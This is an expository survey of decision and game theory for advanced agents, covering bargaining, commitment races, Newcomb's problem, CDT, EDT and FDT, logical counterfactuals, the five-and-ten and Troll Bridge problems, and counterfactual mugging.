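# Commitment, bargaining, acausal coordination and counterfactual reasoning among advanced agents: what theory can settle without the agents

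## The problems, and the ideas needed to state them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. Game theory is the study of what happens when several agents choose at once and each one's result depends on the others' choices. Together they cover old puzzles about threats, promises, bargains and predictions. These puzzles get harder as the agents get more capable, because a capable agent may be able to bind its own future behaviour, inspect another agent's reasoning, or predict that agent's choices well.

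Capable agents with reasonable aims can still do badly together. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and deploy the systems without consulting each other. In the paper's smallest game, each system picks B or S. If both pick B, the first company gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both pick S, each gets 2. If the picks differ, neither gets anything. Suppose the first company trained its system to maximize the total payoff, and the second trained its system to maximize the payoff of whichever company gets less. The first system picks B because the total is 5 rather than 4. The second picks S because the worse-off company gets 2 rather than 1, so the picks differ and both companies get nothing.

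Neither selfishness nor hidden information causes this result. If the two rules were swapped, so that each company's rule favoured the other side, the picks would still differ and the result would still be zero. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that one agent can consider a deal fair while another considers it exploitation, even when both know everyone's payoffs.

This is a failure of bargaining, the problem of how to split gains with an agent whose idea of fairness differs from one's own. The same game also raises the problem of commitment. If the first company could lock its system into B and prove it had done so, the second would do best to go along, since 1 is better than nothing. The second company has the same reason to lock in S first. A third problem is coordination without contact, the question of whether agents that never meet or communicate can still act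 together because they think alike or can predict each other. All three problems depend on counterfactual reasoning, since an agent chooses by comparing what would happen if it took each option, though it will take only one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) stress in *Embedded Agency* that this becomes odd when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. Which action it takes is then a fact about that world, and it is unclear what "the other action would have been better" means.

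### Agents, equilibria and three games

An agent here is anything that chooses among options according to its preferences, such as a person, a firm, a state or a program. Its utility is a number for each outcome, higher for outcomes it likes more. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An option with a 30% chance of utility 10 and a 70% chance of utility 0 therefore has an expected utility of 3. An agent can assign high utility to outcomes that are good for a stranger, so utility is not the same as self-interest.

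A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can do better by changing only its own. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off, and an outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, when no such change is available. Players can be stuck in an equilibrium that all of them would like to leave. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard demonstration (the row player's payoff comes first):

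| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Defecting therefore dominates cooperating, meaning that it does better whatever the other player does. So mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement on it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the game by the order of the four payoffs, so any four numbers in the same order give the same game.

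In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and each can swerve or drive on. The payoffs here are the ones Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses:

| | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Drive on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the one where the other swerves. In a third, both choose at random. If the other driver drives on with probability q, swerving is worth −q and driving on is worth 1 − 11q. These are equal at q = 1/10, so in the third equilibrium each driver drives on with probability 1/10. They then crash in one meeting out of a hundred on average, and each averages −0.1, slightly worse than the 0 each would get if both swerved.

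Chicken is important because a driver can commit to going straight by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. If the other driver sees this, the commitment is credible, meaning that the other driver has good reason to believe it, and can now do no better than swerve. Both drivers know this, so each wants to throw the wheel out first (a commitment race), and if both do so they get −10 each. The throw works only if it is visible, so, as Clifton observes, a driver has less reason to do it if the other can't see.

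The third game is a demand game over 100 units. Each player names an amount without knowing the other's. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, both get nothing. What the players get when they fail to agree is called the disagreement point. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium, whether 50 and 50 or 99 and 1, because a player that asked for more would get nothing and a player that asked for less would get less. (Demands of 100 and 100 are also an equilibrium, though both players get nothing, because neither can do better by changing its demand alone.) So knowing that the players will reach an equilibrium tells you almost nothing about who gets what. If one player demands 60 because it thinks that is its fair share, and the other demands 50 for the same reason, both get nothing, though either 60–40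 or 50–50 would have been better for both.

### Two rules for choosing, and Newcomb's problem

The definition of expected utility above weights outcomes by their probabilities but doesn't specify which probabilities to use. Two answers dominate the literature.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state of the world given that the agent takes the act. Writing u for utility, the value of an act a is

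V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s), summed over the possible states s.

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, the agent lists the hypotheses k about how the things it cares about depend causally on what it does, and weights them by how likely they are, without treating its own act as a clue:

U(a) = Σ P(k) × u(a, k), summed over the hypotheses k.

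The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several other versions of CDT, which agree with this one in the cases that matter here. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) explains the contrast with EDT in terms familiar from statistics. EDT evaluates an act a by the average utility among agents who in fact do a, while CDT uses the average utility that would result if an outside intervention made every agent do a.

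This usually makes no difference. Studying for an exam helps you pass, so it is also evidence that you will pass. The theories lead to different choices when an act is a sign of something good that it does nothing to cause.

Newcomb's problem is the famous case. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before you choose, a predictor examines you and predicts your choice. It puts the million in the opaque box only if it expects you to take that box alone. You know all this, and you know that the predictor is right with probability R, both about people who take one box and about people who take two.

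Under EDT the sums are:

- one box: R × 1,000,000
- both boxes: R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000, which is 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

Taking one box is worth more than taking both when 2,000,000 × R is more than 1,001,000. This means the predictor's accuracy, R, must be above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin flip. At 90% accuracy, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000.

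Under CDT, your act can't change q, your probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for every q and every R.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) insists that in Newcomb's problem, nothing you know about yourself may give the prediction away. Neal criticizes a published vignette in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates all scoff at one-boxers, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, and EDT, like CDT, tells her to take both boxes.

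The argument for taking both boxes is better than it looks to people who first meet it as a way of losing a million dollars. The money is in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is, taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, you get $1,000 instead of nothing. Robert Nozick, the Harvard philosopher who first put the problem into print, sharpened the argument in his reply to readers' letters in Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). He imagined that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that someone stares into it for a week before you choose. This still seems to be the same decision. If the onlooker wished you well, they would hope you take both boxes whatever they saw, and you know this without knowing what they saw.

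Nozick's other case challenges the idea that we should choose an act because it is evidence of a good outcome. A man doesn't know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The man would rather go to graduate school than play professional baseball, but choosing baseball would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick called choosing baseball for that reason "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, because the choice can't change who his father is. Whether the million is in the box is just as settled, so the one-boxer needs to explain why it should be treated differently.

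The obvious objection to two-boxing is that one-boxers get rich. Two-boxers agree, and expect to leave with only $1,000 themselves, but they reply that the setup rewards irrationality. The one-boxer's million was there because of what the predictor expected, and she still passed up another $1,000. They say this holds even if the predictor is perfect. Defenders of CDT can also agree that, before the prediction, it would be rational to turn yourself into a one-boxer if you could. They deny only that one-boxing is rational once the contents of the boxes are fixed.

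None of this resolves the matter, as Nozick recognized. He warned that a clear case cannot settle an unclear one until someone explains why the second is less clear. Of the first 148 letters about the problem, 89 favored one box and 37 favored both. Fifty-seven years after the problem appeared in print, Neal still finds no consensus. Neal would take both boxes in any version that someone could stage today, but only one if the predictor fully simulates your thoughts. You then can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation, and if you are the simulation, your choice determines what goes in the box.

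Newcomb's problem rarely arises in practice, but the Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents who think alike has the same structure, and similar agents are not rare. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If the other player is an exact copy of you and you think it will cooperate with probability p, then under CDT cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 3p + 1, so you defect. Under EDT, you expect the copy to choose as you do, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, and you cooperate. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that the copy need not be exact. If the other player matches your choice with probability r, whichever you choose, then under EDT cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 4 − 3r, so you cooperate when r is greater than two thirds.

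### Where the problems come from

Work on bargaining and commitment goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in the 1950s about how negotiators gain by limiting their own options. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory, invented Newcomb's problem, and Nozick's 1969 essay introduced it to philosophers.

Game theorists built their standard tools for players who cannot see inside one another. In the 1980s a few theorists instead let players submit computer programs that could read each other's source code, rather than choose actions directly. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) traces the idea from papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper, which is the usual reference. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the early papers all describe the same program, which cooperates if the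 other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

From 2009 an online community, much of it on the blog LessWrong, discussed Newcomb's problem with artificial agents in mind. That year Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looked best before any observation and then follows it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, turned much of this discussion into papers. One of them, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), came out of a workshop in April 2013. It thanks Dai and the readers of LessWrong in its acknowledgements and cites earlier work in economics by McAfee and Howard. Later MIRI work produced functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if fixing the output of every copy of its own decision procedure.

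Clifton's 2020 agenda, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, added a different motive, which was the concern that powerful AI systems might make threats, fight or fail to agree, with losses that grow with the power of the parties. It covers commitment and bargaining alongside the decision theory and borrows heavily from the study of war. It uses the result that two countries who agree on their odds of winning a war would both do better to draw lots at those odds than to fight, since the lottery avoids the losses from fighting.

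### Posing a problem without an implementation

Much of this work deliberately leaves out how the agents are built. Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent inside it, and returns the best action open to that agent. Nobody could run such a procedure, but they want it written down because someone who can't define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to build a method that approximates it. Their obvious first attempt is to list the actions, work out the expected utility of each and choose the highest. This fails because a deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take only one action, and the procedure doesn't specify what the world would be like if the agent took another.

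Clifton's reason for staying abstract is more practical. Nobody knows when very powerful systems will arrive or what they will look like, so it is safer to work on questions that apply to many designs. But, as Clifton admits, real systems may run on a messy set of heuristics that no utility function captures. In that case, a theorem about ideal agents would still be true but would not apply to any real system.

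It therefore helps to ask what would settle any given claim in this area. Some claims are conditional results, which follow by proof from stated assumptions. One example involves an old program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues have formalized the theory of such programs in Lean, a proof checker, which leaves little room to dispute the logic, though plenty to dispute the assumption that each player can read the other's exact code.

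Other claims are normative. They are about what counts as a good decision, which observation alone can't settle. The plainest example is whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Both camps correctly predict that one-boxers would leave richer over a thousand runs, but they still disagree about which choice is right. Sjölander complains that writers keep claiming one theory beats another without saying what they are measuring, and proposes imposing each theory on a whole population and comparing how people fare. Under certain assumptions, a new theory of Sjölander's own does best by that measure. This is progress of a kind, since it turns a clash of intuitions into something provable. But a committed two-boxer can reject the measure, and the dispute then becomes about which measure to use.

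The remaining claims are about how actual agents think, what they can commit to, and how much they resemble each other, so they need evidence. For example, we can't work out from game theory whether two companies' negotiating systems will arrive with the same idea of fairness. Similarly, we can calculate the two-thirds threshold for r in the Prisoner's Dilemma between near-copies, but we have to measure whether a given pair of systems is above it, and the answer could easily change with the kind of choice they face.

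## Reasoning about choices one will not make

Every calculation so far has compared what an agent gets from one option with what it would get from another, although the agent will take only one. When the agent is a program, its choice is the output of a fixed computation. If the program will take the first option, then "the program takes the second option" is mathematically false, like "7 + 5 = 13". Given its own source code and enough time, the program may be able to prove that the statement is false.

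A claim about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output is a logical counterfactual (philosophers also speak of counterpossibles). The two most natural ways of handling such claims both fail. The first is conditional probability, which EDT uses. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, so if the agent is certain that it won't do A, the result is 0/0, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. The second is to deduce what follows from A, but in standard logic everything follows from a falsehood. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, illustrates how badly this fits ordinary thinking. We can sensibly discuss what would happen to the internet's cryptography if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Our answer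 would still seem right after someone proved that P ≠ NP, even though "P = NP" would then formally imply everything.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the world is a program U that outputs 10 if the agent outputs 10, and 5 if the agent outputs 5. The agent is a program A, which has the source code of both programs. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of this form:

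"If A outputs 5 then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though $5 is not better than $10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a sentence P is provable, then P is true. Löb's theorem is that the system can then prove P itself. With □P for "P is provable", it reads

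□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove. This is surprising because it seems that a sensible system should accept that statement for every sentence.

In the following argument, let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5 then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent's search will reach.
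2. The agent then has a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so it outputs 5.
3. U therefore outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not output 10. The second half of P is therefore true as well, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use nothing but the source code of the two programs, so the formal system can go through them too, and it proves □P → P.
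7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The argument uses the theorem only at the last step, to get from "a proof of P would make P true" to an actual proof of P. Because a real proof search has to stop at some point, the argument strictly needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues state such a version, following work by Andrew Critch, and use it to show that certain programs cooperate with copies of themselves.

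The agent has validly proved "if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0", which is true because the agent takes the $5. Its mistake is to treat that sentence as information about what the $10 bill is worth. More thinking won't correct this, and neither will experience, since the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have got.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, and describes an agent that checks proofs supplied from outside. Whoever supplies them can steer the agent into a bad choice using only valid proofs.

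Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it doesn't. An agent that looked at short proofs first, and acted on whichever it found, would take the $10, since it's very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if we replace U with a program that behaves identically and is much harder to analyse, the proof of face value gets longer, while the spurious proof hardly grows because it doesn't depend on working out what U does. The agent then finds the spurious proof first.

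People don't have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief is odd but harmless, because she still takes the $10.

### Keeping the agent ignorant of its own choice

The trouble comes from an agent knowing what it will do, so one repair is to prevent it from knowing. Under the chicken rule, if an agent finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. Doing so would make the proof's conclusion false, so an agent whose logic is consistent will never find such a proof. No action can then look bad merely because the agent provably won't take it.

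Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that gets the same protection from the order of its search. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. If it could prove that it won't take action a, it could also prove that a leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a falsehood. It would then take either a, which is a contradiction, or some other action that provably leads to the best outcome. So the procedure gets the best outcome that it can prove is available, provided that it can always tell whether a proof exists, which no real program can.

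The procedure works only when the agent evaluates itself. Suppose we use it to find the best output for a different program, one that always outputs Low. High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The program provably never outputs Medium, so the statement "if it outputs Medium, the result is 3" is true. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it returns Medium, even though High is worth more.

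*Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a worse problem with the chicken rule. An agent can cross a bridge to gain 10, or stay off it and get 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a loss of 10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the simplest version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever action it can prove has the highest utility.

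Suppose the agent can prove that crossing loses 10, but it crosses anyway. It would do this only if it had also proved that crossing leads to something better. Since it can also prove that it crosses, the two results contradict each other, and its logic is inconsistent. The troll would then blow up the bridge, and crossing would indeed lose 10. So if the agent can prove that crossing loses 10, then crossing loses 10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing loses 10, so it stays off the bridge.

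Staying off the bridge is defensible for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But it is strange that the agent becomes certain the bridge would have exploded. For an agent that uses probabilities, this certainty is plainly a mistake. Suppose the agent maximizes expected utility, except that it crosses if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses for that reason. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing ends in an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing raised it by 10, so its refusal doesn't come from weighing the risk.

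### Random exploration and logical probabilities

Because hardware can fail, no real agent is quite certain what it will do, and the probabilities conditional on each choice are well defined. Soares and Fallenstein show why this doesn't solve the problem. In their example, an agent is nearly certain to make a poor choice, and would make the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it makes the best choice, it has been damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so the best choice looks bad. The agent needs to know what would happen if it made that choice undamaged, but the conditional probabilities describe the case where it is damaged.

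A learning agent could instead choose at random now and then to learn what each action brings. This is called epsilon-exploration, and it works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant accept that it often works, but they describe a case where the agent learns the wrong lesson. An applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read her source code. A random theft might benefit her, since the interviewer may be unable to foresee it or may not think a single lapse worth punishing, but a settled policy of stealing would lose her the job. Stealing at random therefore teaches her little about what would happen if she had that policy.

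Exploration doesn't help either if the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb reason and blows up the bridge each time. *Troll Bridge* describes an agent that explores and also reasons about its own logic. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on every round, and then stop once it finds the proof that crossing is bad. A simpler learner that never reasons about proofs keeps crossing if it starts out expecting crossing to go well.

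A more ambitious repair is to give probabilities to mathematical claims that the agent hasn't yet settled, including claims about its own output. The most common method in this literature is logical induction, which sets the probabilities like prices in a market where simple programs, called traders, bet on which claims will prove true. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains how spurious counterfactuals come back. A rich trader bets that a certain action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action, so the bet is never resolved, and the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

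Other proposals replace the rule that connects an action to its consequences. One infers logical counterfactuals from the lengths of proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a world where one action is worth 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other action is worth 5. There, the method counts something as a consequence of the action that intuitively isn't one.

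A more drastic option is to change the logic so that Löb's theorem can't be derived. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to three standard rules combined with self-referential sentences. It argues that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reflect on their own reasoning, and offers two replacements. Changing the logic would block the proof that leads the agent to take the $5 bill, but the agent would still need a way to work out what the $10 bill is worth to it.

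*Troll Bridge* calls the situation a catch-22. An agent needs the chicken rule, or something like it, to avoid spurious proofs, which are common, but the rule leaves it open to the troll. The troll is rarer, but it is just as damaging to the idea that the agent is reasoning properly about its options.

### Functional decision theory

The repairs above all try to find out what follows from an action by proof, conditional probability or experience. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should instead treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*). It should then imagine that output changing, along with everything that depends on it, while all else stays the same.

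If two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are given 6288 + 1048 and one shows 7336, the other will too, although neither affects the other. In functional decision theory (FDT), a good prediction of an agent is like a second calculator working on the same sum. When an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem imagines taking both boxes, it therefore also imagines that the opaque box is empty, so it takes only the opaque box.

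EDT gives the same answer there, but the two theories disagree about the smoking lesion, a problem similar to Nozick's case of the scholar and the gene. A lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading of EDT, you shouldn't smoke. Under FDT you may as well, since the lesion isn't a prediction of your decision and would have been the same if you had decided otherwise.

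FDT also differs from both older theories in Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 once you get there. She can't enforce this, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once you are in the city, paying gains you nothing, so under both CDT and EDT you keep the money. If you can foresee this, you can't honestly promise to pay, and she almost certainly leaves you to die. An FDT agent would pay, so it can promise honestly and get the ride.

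The same reasoning applies to blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish information that would cost an agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays her $1,000, and she sends the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent that pays loses $1,000 every time, while one that refuses loses $1,000,000 only when she wrongly predicts that it will pay. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the threat, as long as she makes that mistake less than once in a thousand times.

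Many philosophers find some of these verdicts unacceptable. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, you can see the million and the thousand. FDT still requires you to leave the thousand, while CDT and EDT both favour taking it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is the same problem as the hitchhiker's, since in each case you get a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if someone predicts that you will later give up $1,000 for nothing. The payoffs do match, but people may want to pay the driver because they owe her something, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention as a possible explanation.

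The remaining dispute is about what a good decision is. The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill have each described versions of the transparent case that make FDT's answer harder to accept. Schwarz published his referee report on the paper in *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why academic philosophers resist the theory. MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in response to the same disagreement.

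### The missing account of logical counterfactuals

A different objection is that nobody has fully defined FDT. An agent that imagines its decision function giving another output is imagining a mathematical impossibility, and the theory needs a rule for what else would change if the output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such a rule the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later defence of the theory, concedes that a full specification also needs a notion of similarity.

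Having the agent imagine using a different function doesn't help. The predictor has modelled the function the agent really uses, so the agent must still work out what the predictor would have done if that function had behaved differently.

Soares and Fallenstein tried to express the rule as a diagram, with arrows for logical connections as well as causal ones. They met two obstacles. The first is recognizing the agent's algorithm wherever it appears in the world, even if someone has disguised it or written it in another programming language. The second is determining how a change in one algorithm's output affects others. This is fairly clear when an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time, but much less clear when the opponent relies on a rough model of the agent, or when its algorithm merely tends to agree with the agent's.

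Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false. This is only a partial answer, because those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas the five-and-ten problem arises for an agent that can prove what it will do.

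Their other reply is that CDT has the same problem in a deterministic world, where an agent can physically take only one action. Philosophers do find this awkward. Schwarz describes two common intuitions about what would have been true if you had chosen differently, that no law of nature would have been broken and that the distant past would have been the same. These seem incompatible under determinism. So CDT needs an impossible supposition too, but its users have well-tested methods for drawing causal diagrams and discovering what belongs in them, while FDT has no counterpart to these methods.

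Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, defends FDT on this point despite favouring CDT. He observes that most people don't know what algorithm they use to make decisions. For them, "if my algorithm recommended one box" can mean "if I had an algorithm that recommended one box", which describes a possible situation. The problem becomes serious only for agents certain of their own algorithm, which may include artificial agents that can read their source code.

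Even then, Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable. Schwarz had worried that supposing a contradiction would break the rules of probability, since both a sentence and its negation would get probability 1. Kocurek replies that "not" in the agent's supposition need not mean what it means in the rules of probability, so the supposition doesn't break them. But he grants that this doesn't settle which impossible suppositions an agent should take seriously or what probabilities it should give them. He suggests, among other things, letting artificial agents learn which connections serve them best.

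### Three treatments from 2026

Recent work makes parts of the problem precise by assuming that the agent already knows what each choice would lead to. Sjölander does this with causal equations, which turn the population-wide comparison of decision theories into a formula for Newcomb's problem. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor expects two-boxing when everyone follows CDT than when everyone follows EDT. CDT gains x for certain and loses z × Δ on average, so it does better when

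Δ < x/z.

With the usual sums, x/z is 0.001, so EDT does better if changing people's decision theory changes the predictions by more than a tenth of a percentage point. This result is useful because it replaces an argument about rationality with a question about how the predictor works.

Sjölander's argument assumes that agents have correct models of their situation, make a single choice between two options and act independently of each other. He also notices a "touch of circularity" in evidential decision theory (EDT), since the average result among people who take an act depends on who decides to take it. He answers that an agent's model comes first and the facts may then turn out to match it. But the agent that takes the $5 also starts with a belief that its choice makes true, so a match doesn't show that an agent has reasoned well.

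Neal avoids the difficulty by considering human participants who can't work out their own choice in advance. Even choosing by a coin toss can violate his conditions. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart, and predicts each group's likelier choice, is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has decided to take one box with probability 0.8 can infer that the million is there, whichever choice she then makes.

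Neal argues that you might be the predictor's simulation, and that given this possibility, CDT gives the same answer as FDT without using a logical counterfactual. This argument wouldn't apply to a predictor that proved what a program would do from its source code without running it. Neal also sets perfect predictors aside and leaves artificial participants out of the standard problem, which leaves the hardest cases for an agent that knows its own code unresolved.

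The third treatment, infra-Bayesianism, starts from the fact that an agent inside the world is too small to hold a complete model of it. It represents an environment by a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The agent evaluates each policy under the distribution least favourable to that policy, and picks the one that does best. When the agent observes something, it keeps track of the value it would have received in the possibilities that the observation ruled out, so that its later choices stay consistent with its earlier plan.

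Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version and tried it on Newcomb's problem. The transparent box held 1 and the opaque box held 10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor of accuracy α read that policy and predicted one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's expected reward is therefore

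10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

This rises with p when α is above 0.55, and the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. However, the programmers had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the formula linking its policy to the prediction. It had nothing to learn, so the worst case was the same as the ordinary expected value. The result comes from choosing a policy in a world that responds to policies, and the experiment doesn't show how an agent could discover that it lives in such a world.

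The sets of distributions made a difference in another test, where the option with the higher reward sometimes carried a hidden loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were dangerous, an ordinary Bayesian agent that had assumed a 1% chance of danger had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost a median of 39.6 units of reward because of its caution, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. So far the program handles only small problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state.

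### What is settled, and why promises depend on the rest

Given its code and its logic, the five-and-ten agent provably takes the $5, and the troll's victims provably fail. Evidence about real systems could not overturn these results, though a real system may not reason as the proofs assume. What an agent should suppose when it considers an action it won't take is a normative question. Proofs can rule out some answers by showing their consequences, but someone still has to judge that taking the $5 instead of the $10 is a failure.

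There may also be no single right answer. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* compares logical counterfactuals to subjective probabilities. Two people can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same event if each obeys a few rules of coherence, and the essay suggests looking for similar rules for counterfactuals. An agent could then prove that "if I cross, the bridge explodes" and still expect a good result from crossing when it compares its options, which blocks the troll's argument. The drawback is that two coherent agents could disagree about what would have happened without either being wrong.

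Promises and threats often have conditions that never come about. Suppose a program commits to retaliate if attacked, and everyone can prove that no attack will come. If we read the commitment as a material conditional, it is then true of every program, including one that would do nothing, because its condition is false. The parties can avoid this problem by checking what the code does when given the input "attacked", whether or not that input ever arrives.

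This remedy is not available when a promise depends on what another program would have done. For example, a program might promise "I will cooperate if you would have defected had I defected" to another program that reads its source code. The second program's response to the actual code is fixed. To say what it would have done otherwise, the parties must agree either on which other code to imagine in the promiser's place or on a logical counterfactual. Different choices can give different answers about whether the promiser has kept its word.

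## Choosing a policy before learning anything

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced a problem in which you get nothing for the money you hand over, unlike in Parfit's hitchhiker, where your $1,000 gets you a ride. Omega, a being that never lies and predicts people perfectly, has tossed a fair coin. It landed heads, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it landed tails, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid the $100 after heads. (Nesov has heads and tails the other way round.) You had never heard of this game, and you will never play it again.

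Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying just costs you $100, and both CDT and EDT have you refuse. Unlike one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, paying isn't evidence of any gain, because you already know how the coin landed. Nesov also blocks an escape through quantum physics by assuming that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of reality, so that practically no other version of you collects the $10,000.

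Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If it has probability r of correctly predicting what you would do after heads, paying is the better policy in advance when 5,000 × (2r − 1) > 50, or r > 0.505.

One reader of Nesov's post compared the problem to a lottery. Two $100 tickets are left, and one wins $10,000. While you are out, your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would pay Bob back. Other readers objected that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that nothing in the story makes Bob's generosity depend on whether you would repay him. You have no friendship with Omega to protect, so paying Omega is harder to defend.

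### The formula

A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make. In updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent chooses the policy

π* = argmax E_p(u | my policy is π), taken over all policies π.

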